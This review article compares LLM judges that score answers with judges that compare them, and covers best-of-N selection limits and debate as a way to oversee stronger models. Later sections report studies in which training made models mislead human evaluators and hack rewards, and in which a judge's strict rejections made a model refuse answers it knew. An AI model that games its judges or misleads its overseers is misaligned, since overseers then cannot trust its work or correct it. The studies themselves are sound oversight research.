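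*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, by Eddie Landesberg, tests whether scores that look reasonable overall are good enough for choosing the best of several answers. GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, on a scale of 0 to 100. The correlation between its scores and the quality labels supplied with the dataset was 0.47, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

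Although many developers would accept a judge with that figure, picking the top-scoring answer to each prompt captured only 21.0% of the improvement that perfect selection would have made over random choice. Landesberg calls this share recovery. GPT-5's pick was the best of the four answers 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for a random pick.

The correlation is misleading because it gives credit for knowing which prompts got good answers, which is no help in choosing among the answers to one prompt. Suppose the generator writes four notices about bin collection, which is easy, and four reports on the pipes, which is hard:

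| Task | True quality of the four candidates | Judge's scores |
|---|---|---|
| Notice about bins | 92, 90, 88, 86 | 90, 90, 90, 90 |
| Report on pipes | 60, 50, 40, 30 | 50, 50, 50, 50 |

Across all eight texts, the correlation between quality and score is 0.94, because the judge scores the notices higher than the pipe reports, and they are better. But the official never has to choose between a notice and a pipe report. The four pipe reports have equal scores, so the official picks one at random and gets a quality of 45 on average. Perfect selection would give 60. The judge's recovery on this task is 0%, because its scores do no better than a random pick. A judge whose scores led the official to the report worth 50 would recover (50 − 45)/(60 − 45), or 33%.

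In Landesberg's data, differences between prompts accounted for 81% of the variation in the quality labels. Subtracting each prompt's average lowered the correlation from 0.47 to 0.27. Ties were also a problem, since GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores and gave both answers the same score in about two-thirds of pairs.

A stronger judge can still do well by scoring. On a sample of 500 prompts, GPT-5.2 had a within-prompt correlation of 0.70 and recovered 69.4% of the possible gain. Llama-3.3-70B, the weakest of the five judges on that sample, recovered 18.6%.

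### What direct comparison recovers

Landesberg also had GPT-5 compare the answers in 7,000 pairs directly. Recovery rose from 21.1% with separate scores to 61.2%, largely because comparing almost eliminated ties. In 3,662 of the pairs, GPT-5 had scored both answers equally although one was labeled better. When it compared those answers, it chose a winner 97.9% of the time and was right in 78.5% of cases, so it could detect many differences that its scores did not record. The recovery figures are somewhat inflated because 500 of the pairs included a deliberately bad answer.

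The gain is less certain when there are more than two candidates. Landesberg found that recovery rose from 20.7% to 51.3% on sets of four when using whatever comparisons were available, but almost none of those sets had a verdict for all six pairs. Comparing did worse than scoring in a stricter test where the judge compared every pair. GPT-4.1-mini recovered 12.3% by comparing and 26.2% by scoring on 100 prompts, while GPT-5 recovered 68.6% by comparing and 79.8% by scoring on 40 prompts. Comparing also used more than twice as many tokens, the units of text that developers pay for. These samples are small, and GPT-5's scores recovered almost four times as much on the 40 prompts as in the main study. The test can't establish that scoring is generally better with four candidates, but a gain on pairs may not carry over to larger sets.

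Comparing can also make judges agree more. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, studied judges that rank whole AI systems. If judges differ in which systems they favor, asking one judge more questions won't remove its particular leanings. However many questions a single judge answers, the reliability of its ranking can't exceed

V(systems) / (V(systems) + V(systems × judges))

where V(systems) is the variance due to differences between systems, and V(systems × judges) is the variance due to judges favoring different systems. When current models scored answers from 0 to 5, this ceiling was between 0.798 and 0.929, depending on the set of questions. When judges instead compared each system's answers with those of a fixed baseline, it was 0.986, with a 95% interval from 0.934 to 1.

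That estimate rests on only 11 systems. The ceiling also measures agreement, so judges that share a bias would do well on it. Better scoring instructions also raised the ceiling. On the MT-Bench benchmark, it rose from 0.623 to 0.798 when Anand replaced a generic prompt with the benchmark's own, which has a wider scale and supplies reference answers to some questions.

A better way of scoring can close part of the gap with comparison. Wang and colleagues averaged a judge's possible verdicts instead of keeping only the most likely one, and did the same with scores. On pairs of answers with a known winner, averaging raised the accuracy of GPT-4o's scores from 84.0% to 88.0%, while comparing reached 90.5%. Smaller judges often did better by scoring than by comparing. Llama-3.1-8B was right 79.3% of the time with averaged scores and 74.2% when it named the better answer. Wang and colleagues suggest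 that using two texts at once takes a more capable judge.

In other cases the scores are in the right order but in the wrong place on the scale. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) attributes comparison's advantage in reviewing research papers to this problem, because the advantage disappeared after recalibration. Recalibrating would help an official decide which reports pass a threshold, but it wouldn't help choose the best of eight, since moving every score by the same rule leaves their order unchanged. When Landesberg recalibrated judges' scores this way, recovery barely changed.

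### When the judge responds to tone

In *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues provide the main evidence in favor of scoring. They recorded which of two MT-Bench answers a judge preferred, then had another model rewrite the losing answer to sound more assertive, more elaborate or more flattering without changing its content. If the judge then preferred the rewritten answer, they counted a flip. The judges were four open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters.

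Comparisons flipped in about 35% of cases and scores in about 9%. The type of rewriting made little difference. Assertiveness flipped 35.5% of comparisons and 9.0% of scores, elaborate language 35.2% and 9.25%, and flattery 34.9% and 9.7%. Larger size didn't make the judges more reliable either, since in comparisons the 70-billion-parameter Llama model flipped more often than the 3-billion one.

A low flip rate doesn't prove that a judge is good, because a judge that gave every answer the same score would never flip. MT-Bench also has no answer key to show whether a flip was a mistake. Tripathi and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with formatting instructions that a program can check, such as writing exactly three paragraphs or including certain keywords. They told the judges to consider only whether an answer followed these instructions.

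When both answers followed every instruction, and a tie was therefore correct, judges gave equal scores in 85–93% of cases but declared a tie in only 2–7% of comparisons. Tripathi and colleagues then paired a correct answer with an assertive one that broke some of the instructions. Judges that compared the answers chose the correct one much less often than they had without the assertive tone, especially when the other answer broke only one or two of its three instructions. Accuracy by scoring hardly changed, so the scores were not stable merely because judges ignored the differences between answers.

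The same weakness affected rankings. When Tripathi and colleagues made the three lowest-ranked models' answers more assertive, those models rose sharply in a ranking based on comparisons but less in one based on scores. A generator trained on such comparisons could likewise raise its reward by writing "The town must replace every pipe" instead of "Replacement is probably the best option." However, all four judges were older open-weight models, and newer ones may be less affected by tone.

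### Position, length and language

The order in which a judge sees the answers can also affect a comparison. Anand found that a system's answers won 8.6 percentage points more often when they came first than when they came second, and the difference reached 25 points for one system. The median improvement in the published win rates that Anand collected was smaller, at 7.0 points. Only 15.9% of the audited papers controlled the order.

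Running each comparison in both orders cancels the average advantage of either position and identifies verdicts that depend on order. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) had four small open-weight models decide which of two passages better answered a search query. Human assessors had already graded one passage higher. Swapping the order reversed 24–45% of the verdicts. When a model chose the same passage both times, it agreed with the assessors in 85–93% of cases. The models' confidence would not have identified most of the reversals, because in about three-quarters of them the model had assigned more than 95% probability to its choice in each order.

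Scoring is also subject to position bias. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) argue in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* that a judge choosing a score from a written scale is in effect answering a multiple-choice question. Judges favored scores at certain positions in the list, and when they scored several criteria at once, the order of the criteria also affected the results. For most models, averaging over a few random orders reduced the error.

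Length affects scores too. The models gave lower scores to passages that Yu and colleagues had shortened without changing their meaning. Lengthening tended to raise the scores of weak passages, although it could lower the scores of strong ones. On a four-level scale, the models graded 45–67% of passages higher than the human assessors did. An official who let such a judge decide which reports are acceptable would approve too many.

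Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness or Fluency?*, tested language bias by asking judges to choose between a correct and an incorrect answer in different languages. When the question was in English, most judges were more accurate if the correct answer was also in English, because they tended to choose the English answer whether or not it was right. A preference for predictable text could account for only part of this bias, since judges still favored English over Chinese when the answers were equally predictable. Earlier studies that Zhou and colleagues cite found that models also give lower scores to answers in languages with less training data, so scoring answers separately doesn't avoid the problem.

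### Human judges

People are usually more consistent when they compare. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, ran seven experiments with 100 online workers each, randomly assigning every worker to one format. Some estimated a number for each item, such as a person's age, while others saw two items and chose the one with the larger number. To put the formats on equal terms, the researchers checked which item in a pair had received the higher estimate and counted a tie as half an error. Five of the tasks had correct answers:

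| Task | Errors, comparing | Errors, scoring | Median time, comparing | Median time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitches of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |

Workers made fewer errors and took less time on every task when they compared than when they scored. Comparing saved the most time when they looked for spelling mistakes in paragraphs of text, but they still chose the wrong paragraph 40% of the time, which is not much better than guessing. A pipe report is more like those paragraphs than like a circle. A comparison also gives less information than a number, so Shah and colleagues recommend comparing only if the error rate is low enough to make up for the lost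 information.

Expert judgments of quality show a similar pattern. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026), 15 experts, five for each of three genres, judged 150 Chinese paintings by both comparing and scoring them. Their agreement was 0.795 when they compared and 0.697 when they scored, on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). The experts made about twelve comparisons for every score, but agreement was still higher for comparisons when the researchers equalized the number of judgments. *To Rate or Not To Rate* (2021), a study of computer-generated gestures, also found that comparisons were more reliable than ratings (0.77 versus 0.62).

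*Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason for the difference. Professional translators marked errors in machine translations, either one translation at a time or with two side by side. When two Chinese-to-English translations contained the same error, the translators marked it consistently 27% of the time when they saw the translations separately and 68% of the time when they saw them side by side. A translator who catches the error in one translation but misses it in the other creates a difference in score that doesn't reflect a difference in quality.

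This also explains why the translators declared more ties when comparing, the opposite of what AI judges do. They gave equal scores to about 7% of pairs when marking translations separately, but called 16–19% of pairs equal when choosing the better one. Compared with marking separately, choosing barely improved agreement between translators, from 0.22 to 0.24 for Chinese to English and from 0.23 to 0.24 for English to German, where 1 is perfect agreement. Marking errors side by side raised it to 0.25 and 0.36. In both side-by-side formats, agreement was highest for the shortest texts, which suggests that an official's comparisons of 900-word reports would be less reliable.

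Tripathi and colleagues gave the worse item a misleading tone, but none of these experiments did. They are good evidence that people compare more consistently than they score, but they don't show whether comparing makes people easier to sway.

### How both findings can hold

Comparison makes small differences visible, including differences that don't matter. Suppose a judge's impression of report A is 71 and of report B is 69, because A gives slightly better advice. If the judge rounds its scores to the nearest 5, both reports score 70, while a direct comparison correctly favors A. Now suppose someone rewrites B in a more confident tone, which raises the judge's impression of B to 72 without improving the advice. The rounded scores are still tied at 70, but a direct comparison now wrongly favors B.

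In Landesberg's study, rounding produced many tied scores that hid which advice was better, so breaking the ties helped. In Tripathi and colleagues' formatting test, the answers were equally good and rounding hid only an irrelevant difference in tone, so the ties were correct and breaking them could only do harm. When the difference in quality is large, judges will usually find it whether they compare or score. GPT-5's comparisons in Landesberg's study were right 66.3% of the time for the smallest differences in quality and 94.1% for the largest.

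The risk is therefore greatest when candidates are similar, as eight reports from one generator tend to be. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models judge pairs of good answers to 29 tasks, repeating each comparison 50 times. The average scores for the two answers differed by only 0.19 points out of ten for one model and 0.36 for the other, yet both models still picked winners. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts on a pair went against the majority. A majority vote needed 11 repeats to have a 95% probability of matching the result of all 50. Repetition won't help if the judge consistently prefers one answer for its tone.

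### What to measure before choosing a format

An overseer can test both comparison and scoring on a small set of cases for which experts have identified the better answers. The candidate answers should come from the generator that the judge will oversee, with as many per prompt as in actual use. Adding obviously bad answers makes a judge look better than it is. In Landesberg's study, adding them raised the overall correlation from 0.47 to 0.82 and recovery from 21.0% to 67.2%, although the judge was no better at choosing among similar answers.

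For best-of-N, the most useful measurements are recovery and how often the judge picks the best candidate. If scoring does badly, the overseer should check how many pairs tie and whether experts also consider those pairs equal. If experts see a difference, comparing the candidates directly or averaging over the judge's possible scores may help. If experts consider them equal too, forcing a choice will add noise or reward style.

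The overseer should also run every comparison in both orders and count the reversals. To test for sensitivity to style, they can rewrite some losing answers to be more confident, longer or more flattering, and ask an expert to confirm that the content is unchanged. They can then count how often the verdict flips in each format. This test matters most if the verdicts will be used as a reward. A few repeated runs will show how much of the remaining disagreement is random.

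If scoring and comparing are about equally reliable, the choice between them may depend on how much the model has to read. A model reads 7,200 words to score eight pipe reports, but about 100,000 to compare all 28 pairs of reports in both orders.

Some overseers will need both comparisons and scores, because comparisons alone can't establish that any report is good enough. Zhao and colleagues ranked the paintings by comparison, then set the scale using paintings whose scores the experts agreed on. The official could do the same by having engineers score a few reports and then using comparisons to place the others among them.

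## What can go wrong when the overseer picks from answers the model wrote?

An official who asks for more pipe reports is more likely to receive an acceptable one. But having more reports doesn't improve the official's judgment, and it creates more chances to mistake a flawed report for a good one.

### Coverage and selection

Suppose each candidate is correct with probability p, independently of the others. All N candidates are then wrong with probability (1 − p)^N, so

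coverage = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If p is 0.1, ten candidates give a coverage of 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%.

Now add a verifier that accepts a correct candidate with probability t and a wrong one with probability f, and let the overseer pick at random among the accepted candidates. A verifier with t = 0.9 and f = 0.2 sounds fairly good. But wrong candidates are nine times as common as correct ones, so most of what it accepts is wrong:

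| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct candidates | 9% | 1% | 10% |
| Wrong candidates | 18% | 72% | 90% |

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives the exact success rate for this procedure. Let s = tp + f(1 − p) be the probability that the verifier accepts a candidate, here 0.27. It accepts at least one of N candidates with probability 1 − (1 − s)^N. Each accepted candidate is correct with probability tp/s, however many others the verifier accepts. Multiplying the two gives

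P(success) = (tp/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

With ten candidates this is 1/3 × (1 − 0.73^10), or about 32%, roughly half the coverage. As N grows, the second factor approaches 1 and the success rate approaches one third, which it can never exceed:

| Candidates | Coverage | Correct answer delivered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9% |
| 5 | 41% | 26% |
| 10 | 65% | 32% |
| 20 | 88% | 33% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 33% |

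Only a better verifier or a better generator can raise this ceiling. If the verifier never rejected a correct candidate, the ceiling would rise only to 36%, but if it wrongly accepted 2% of incorrect candidates instead of 20%, the ceiling would rise to 83%. The ceiling falls as the task gets harder. If only one candidate in a hundred is correct, the original verifier's ceiling is about 4%, so the verifier helps least on hard tasks, where an overseer has most reason to ask for many candidates.

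Other ways of selecting can stall too. Iyengar reports that choosing the most common answer among Llama-3-8B-Instruct's solutions to competition mathematics problems stays near 43% correct, while coverage reaches 98%. But the software-repair selector that Sunkaraneni and colleagues tested came within 2.6 points of coverage.

### Where correct answers get lost

In *Fewer Bits, More Tries*, Galanti, Susskind and Malach (2026) trace failed selections to their causes. They had small models write many programs for each task, along with the tests for choosing among them. They then used a selection rule that looks for groups of programs that passed the same tests. If a correct program and a wrong one pass and fail the same tests, no rule that relies on those tests can tell them apart.

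On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems, the rule solved 26.3% of tasks when choosing from 500 attempts at each. The best possible use of the same test results would have solved 34.0%, so the rule lost 7.7 points. Another 9 points were lost because the tests gave identical results for correct and wrong programs. In the remaining 57% of tasks, none of the 500 programs was correct.

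An overseer who saw only the 26.3% might spend money on a better selection rule, which could recover less than eight percentage points. On another benchmark, BigCodeBench, the tests were the main weakness. Choosing among 50 attempts from a 7-billion-parameter model with some of the benchmark's own tests produced a correct program for 67.9% of tasks, compared with 53.5% when using the model's tests.

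If all eight pipe reports leave out relining, the official is in the same position as the 57%. *LLM-as-an-Improver* (Tomihari and Ichikawa, 2026) points out that a verifier often produces useful criticism in such cases, but selection discards it. The paper's method feeds the criticism back to the generator, which repairs the two best candidates and tries one new approach. The verifier then chooses again. This solved some programming tasks on which every original candidate was wrong. Across 16 combinations of model and benchmark, the method beat plain selection in nine, tied in four and did worse in three, mostly by small margins. It depends on the verifier noticing the right fault.

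### When no candidate is right

The verifier in the formula can reject every candidate. Best-of-N can do this only if the overseer adds a "none of these" option, like the "both are bad" vote in comparisons, and the judge uses it.

*When the Right Answer Is Missing* (Zhong, Li and Lai, 2026) tested whether Jev, a model that picks from a fixed list of options instead of writing text, would notice when every candidate answer was wrong. Each question gave Jev a sum, such as 674 + 27 − 60, with three candidate answers and a "none" option. When the correct answer was in the list, Jev chose it 99% of the time. When all three candidates were wrong, it chose "none" only 7% of the time. For the sum above, which equals 641, the candidates were 642, 639 and 644, and Jev chose 639.

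Jev could do the arithmetic. When the researchers used its built-in yes-or-no format to ask about each candidate separately, it rejected all three in 99% of the sets that had no correct answer. When it had to answer the same questions by choosing between "true" and "false", it rejected all three in only 27% of those sets. Renaming the "none" option barely helped.

The failure was limited in other ways too. Jev made no mistakes on questions about refund policies, and Qwen3.5-9B, a model that reasons before answering, got all the same sums right. Still, anyone who tested Jev only on lists containing a correct answer would have thought it almost flawless.

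Zhong and colleagues also found a simple partial fix. Jev tended to give "none" a higher probability when no answer was right, even if another option scored higher still. They therefore rejected the whole list whenever the probability of "none" passed a threshold, which they set on separate problems. Correct rejections rose from 7% to 79%, and accuracy on lists with a correct answer fell only to 97%. To set such a threshold for pipe reports, the official would need some sets of reports in which an engineer had found none acceptable.

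### Mistakes that candidates and judges share

The coverage formula uses one value of p, but some tasks are much harder than others. Suppose a generator succeeds 20% of the time on half its tasks and never on the rest. Its average success rate is still 10%, but ten attempts give 45% coverage instead of the 65% the formula predicts, and no number of attempts can raise coverage above 50%. Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *When More Sampling Hurts* that any variation in difficulty makes coverage lower than the average success rate would suggest.

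On average, Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves a problem in Iyengar's mathematics data 27% of the time. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would be expected to include a correct answer for 96% of them. The actual figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. Using a second generator may not help much, since Gemma-7B tends to fail on the same ones.

Majority voting is especially vulnerable to mistakes that the model's answers share. Bay and Yearick show that as samples accumulate, the vote settles on the model's most common answer, whether or not it is correct. If that answer is wrong, a vote over a few samples might avoid it by luck, but a vote over many almost never will.

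Judges also share mistakes. In Iyengar's data, a third of the wrong answers to one set of mathematics problems fooled at least six of eight AI judges. When some wrong answers are this convincing, asking a judge repeatedly can make matters worse. The earlier verifier, which accepts 90% of correct candidates and 20% of wrong ones, might reach that 20% because a third of the wrong candidates are plausible and fool it 60% of the time, while the rest never do. If the overseer asks it about each candidate many times and takes the majority verdict, it will accept nearly every correct candidate, but also nearly every plausible wrong one. The share of wrong candidates accepted then rises from 20% to 33%, and the ceiling on success falls from 33% to 25%.

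More verdicts lower the ceiling if they increase wrong acceptances by a larger factor than correct acceptances. Iyengar found that real judges' verdicts did this on the mathematics problems but not on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

### Is the verifier selecting or solving?

A verifier can pick the right answer by recognizing it among the candidates, or by solving the question unaided and then finding the match. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) separates the two using questions about long videos. It measures each verifier's accuracy with and without the candidates in view, and calls the difference the Selection Increment.

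On the Video-Holmes benchmark, one model wrote eight answers to each question. A single answer was correct 55.6% of the time, a majority vote 58.9%, and at least one of the eight 78.8%. Verifiers then watched parts of the video themselves and chose an answer:

| Verifier | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with candidates | Selection Increment | Margin over the vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 32.5% | 51.8% | +19.3 | −7.1 |
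| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.1% | 62.0% | +7.9 | +3.1 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 59.4% | 61.9% | +2.5 | +2.8 |

The weakest verifier gained the most from seeing the candidate answers but was less accurate than a vote among them. The stronger verifiers beat the vote, but much of their accuracy came from answering the questions on their own. Even GPT-5.6 Sol's lead over the vote was no longer statistically significant under stricter scoring that credited only answers from the candidate list. On another benchmark, TempCompass, Muse Spark beat the vote by almost eight points but would have scored about a point higher without seeing the candidates.

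When a verifier succeeds by solving the task itself, its success is not evidence that choosing an answer is easier than producing one. The official is relying on choosing to be easier, but is more like the weak verifier, who gets real help from the candidate answers and still chooses badly. The official also can't choose by majority vote, because no two 900-word reports will match.

### The case for seeing several candidates

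Comparing several candidate answers can still help a judge find errors. *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* (Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi, 2025) notes that language models often miss a mistake when reading a solution but can identify it once told where to look. Where two solutions disagree, at least one must be wrong, so the disagreement shows the judge where to look.

In an example from Guan and Du, the task is to count the ways to arrange the numbers 1 to 7 around a circle so that no two neighbors have a product above 20, with rotations counted as different. One solution gives 8 arrangements and the other gives 56. Both correctly put 7 between 1 and 2, which allows two orders, and count four ways to fit the other four numbers. But only the second multiplies by the seven places where the 7 could go. Someone reading the first solution alone could easily miss the omission, but the extra factor of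 seven in the second makes it easy to spot.

Zhao and colleagues also showed that a verifier can find a rare correct answer that a majority vote would miss. They had Gemini 1.5 Pro write 200 solutions to each of 15 problems from a mathematics examination, check every solution repeatedly, and compare the top ones directly if their scores were close. This method solved eight problems, compared with four by majority vote and one by a single attempt. On one problem, 124 of the 200 solutions gave the same wrong answer and only one was correct. The verifier gave the correct solution a score of 98% and the common wrong answer 36%.

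More surprisingly, selection became more accurate as the number of candidates grew, even when the researchers counted only problems with at least one correct candidate. Their explanation is that a larger pool is more likely to contain a correct solution that is also rigorous and clear, and therefore easier to verify.

Choosing among answers doesn't always help. *Time to REFLECT* (2026), a study of judges for AI research agents, found that judges were less accurate when they had to pick a verified piece of work from among four to seven flawed alternatives than when they scored it against one. The overseer also can't use disagreement between answers to find a mistake they all make, such as an option that all eight pipe reports leave out.

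### Why stronger selection favors faults the judge cannot see

A judge's scores usually rise with quality, but not perfectly. Suppose that out of every 100 pipe reports, 79 are visibly weak and score 5 out of ten, 20 are sound and score 8, and one scores 10 because it hides a serious fault behind excellent writing. The official always keeps the top-scoring report:

| Reports to choose from | Chance of keeping a sound one |
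|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 10 | 81% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 500 | under 1% |

Selection works well at first because it removes faults the official can see. But as the number of reports grows, so does the chance that one has the hidden fault, and the official picks that one whenever it appears. Iyengar's analysis of top-score selection shows that, in general, the success rate approaches the share of correct candidates among those with the highest possible score as the number of candidates grows. If most of those are sound, more sampling is safe. But an overseer who has checked only typical reports has little evidence about whether the highest-scoring ones are sound.

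Reinforcement learning applies the same pressure by changing the model that writes the reports, so that reports with the hidden fault are no longer rare. The best-known evidence that this can fool people comes from Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train small models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs, with rewards meant to imitate human approval. People then had three minutes to judge an answer or ten minutes to judge a program.

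After the models were trained, people approved their work 6 to 14 percentage points more often, but the work was barely more correct. For stories, the share of wrong work that people approved rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with a reward model built for the task, and from 46.7% to 70.2% with one trained on general preferences. For programs, it rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. The models had learned to invent or cherry-pick evidence from the stories and to write programs that were harder to read.

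A later critique by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, weakens this evidence. They found that the study's code cut the stories so short during training that about 87% of the questions lacked the information needed to answer them, and that the reward model never saw the stories. The generator could therefore learn to sound right but could hardly learn to answer correctly. When they supplied the full stories and used a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72% and the reward hacking disappeared.

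The cut stories may not fully explain the hacking. When Chandna and colleagues went back to the cut stories but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, yet the hacking did not return. They reran only one of the three setups, without human judges, and they accept that optimizing for approval creates an incentive to mislead. The original result is therefore weak evidence about training in which the judge has the facts. It remains relevant to judges who lack them. An official who knows nothing about pipe coatings is in a similar position to a reward model that wasn't given the story.

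*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) reports a later test that involved no training. A small model, Qwen3-1.7B, wrote 16 programs for each of 120 problems and judged them without an answer key, while hidden tests checked which ones worked. Choosing the judge's favorite of the 16 instead of taking a single program raised the judge's approval rate from about 47% to 88%, but the share of programs that worked rose only from 27% to 29%. With a larger judge, the gap after selection between the approval rate and the share that worked was 38 points instead of 59.

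Training on school arithmetic widened the gap between how often a model approved its own answers and how often they were correct. Zhou rewarded the model for answers it approved, in a format that gave it little room to reason. Its approval rate rose from 72% to 94%, while its accuracy stayed at about 20%. When the reward came from the answer key instead, approval did not become inflated. The gap can never exceed the model's error rate, so the danger is greatest on tasks the model usually gets wrong. When the model could reason freely and was right about 80% of the time, the gap was only around 10 points.

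Adding judges did not solve the problem. Zhou required three models from different developers to approve each answer, and they still unanimously accepted more than half of the wrong answers from the trained generator. When Zhou used unanimous approval as the reward, the share of wrong answers that all three accepted rose from 41% to 73%.

Training can spread a judge's unfair rejections too. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know", with another model as judge. One strict judge rejected 11 of the 12 correct training answers about capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. On questions it had never seen in training, the trained model then refused to name 98% of the former capitals it had known. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it gave the right answer to 94% of the questions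 it had refused, so it still knew most of those capitals.

By contrast, wrong answers that a lenient judge had rewarded mostly stayed with the questions where they arose, while the judge's doubt about a whole kind of question spread. A majority vote of five judges caused nearly the same loss. Neither overall accuracy nor the overall refusal rate revealed it, so an overseer would have to check each kind of question separately.

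Zhou did find one effective defense, making the judge write down its own answer before using the candidate's. On the arithmetic problems, a judge told to recompute the answer still accepted 72% of wrong answers, but it accepted only 1% when it had to commit to its own answer first. However, that judge could solve 93% of the problems unaided. On the programming tasks, the defense helped the larger judges but made the smallest one worse, because its own solutions were mostly wrong. The defense also needs a final answer that either matches or doesn't. The official choosing among eight pipe reports has no such answer to commit to, and would have much less need to choose among them if they could write a sound report themselves.

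## Can debate narrow a long answer to one claim a judge can check?

Debate is a method for finding a small question that a judge can check and whose answer settles the large one. For example, an official who couldn't write a sound pipe report may still be able to check the town's records for one street. Two AI models argue in front of the judge, and because each is trying to win, each has a reason to show the judge where the other is wrong.

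Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed debate as a way to train models on tasks too complicated for people to judge directly. In the simplest version, two models each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. The judge decides which model gave the most true and useful information, and the game is zero-sum. This turns the open question into a choice between the models' two answers, and then into a dispute over whichever claim they end up contesting. After training, the model can answer without a debate.

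The proposal depends on the assumption that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether this holds in a particular setting.

### Following one dispute down

Suppose two copies of one model, Alice and Bob, debate what the town should do about its pipes. Alice says the town should replace every pipe over ten years. Bob says it should reline them at half the cost. Alice objects that the pipes are too corroded to reline. Bob replies that last year's inspection found enough sound metal in nine out of ten pipes. Alice objects that the inspectors looked only at the newest pipes. Bob replies that page 12 of the inspection report covers Mill Street, which has the oldest pipes in town. The official turns to page 12, finds Mill Street, and declares Bob the winner.

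The official didn't have to know how much corrosion a coating can tolerate. Each statement, if true, defeats the one before it, so the last claim decides the dispute. The debaters also left out most of what an engineer would discuss, such as traffic, water pressure and the price of steel. Irving and colleagues expect well-trained debaters to choose their best available arguments, so one line of argument would be evidence about all the others. They compare this to the board game Go, where a novice can't tell whether a professional's move is good but can count the score at the end of a game between two professionals.

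For the same reason, a debater who switches arguments loses. If Alice responded to Bob by proposing to replace only the pipes that had already burst, she would be admitting her first answer was not the best. The answers can also be long, since the debaters could each write a 900-word report at the start and show the official only the sentences in dispute.

Some disputes need a more systematic search. Suppose Alice says there are nine primes up to 20, when there are eight. She has to split her count, so she says five are from 1 to 10 and four are from 11 to 20. Since the total is wrong, at least one half must be wrong, and Bob challenges the first. Alice splits that count the same way, and they continue until she claims that 9 is prime, which the judge can check. Each round halves the range, so exposing a false count of the primes up to a million would take about 20 rounds. The judge only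 has to check that each split adds up and test one number. But Bob has to know which half is wrong in every round.

In theory, debate greatly extends what a limited judge can decide correctly. A judge who can do only a practical amount of computation can check solutions to problems in NP. Irving and colleagues show that with two perfect debaters, the same judge could get right answers to any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a practical amount of memory, however long it takes. They present this as an analogy, because real models don't play perfectly and people misjudge even small claims. Their only experiment used images of handwritten digits. The accuracy of a judge that saw only six pixels rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when debaters chose which pixels to reveal.

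### From fixed options to written answers

Early tests with language models were narrower than the original proposal. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) gave models questions with two fixed options, one of them correct. In open debate, one debater argued for the option the model would have picked on its own, and the other argued against it. They compared this with open consultancy, in which the model argued for its choice without an opponent.

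Consultants persuaded weak judges about as often when they were wrong as when they were right. When an opponent argued the other side, the judges rejected many more of the wrong choices, but also somewhat more of the right ones. Kenton and colleagues had assigned the sides in these debates and identified afterwards which debater was defending the model's own choice. Across all the debates where the judge had the same information as the debaters, it was little or no more accurate than when it answered alone. The models didn't write their own answers in any of these tests, so they could not make an error like leaving out relining.

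In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had a stronger model write a full answer and a weaker model label it correct or incorrect. In consultancy, the stronger model then defended its answer. In debate, a second copy of the stronger model also read the answer, decided for itself whether to agree, and gave its reasons. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles that require working out the rule behind a colored grid. Hidden tests or an answer key showed which labels were right.

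They measured the judge's labels with macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies correct answers and how well it identifies incorrect ones. Accuracy would overstate the skill of a judge that approves everything. If 70% of the answers are correct, that judge is right 70% of the time, but its macro-F1 is 0.41 because it never identifies an incorrect answer.

Debate raised macro-F1 by 14 to 16 points for three pairs of models and had no clear effect on the other two. The last two columns show how often the judge worked through the answer itself when it reached a correct verdict:

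| Debater and judge | Task | Gain over consultancy | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

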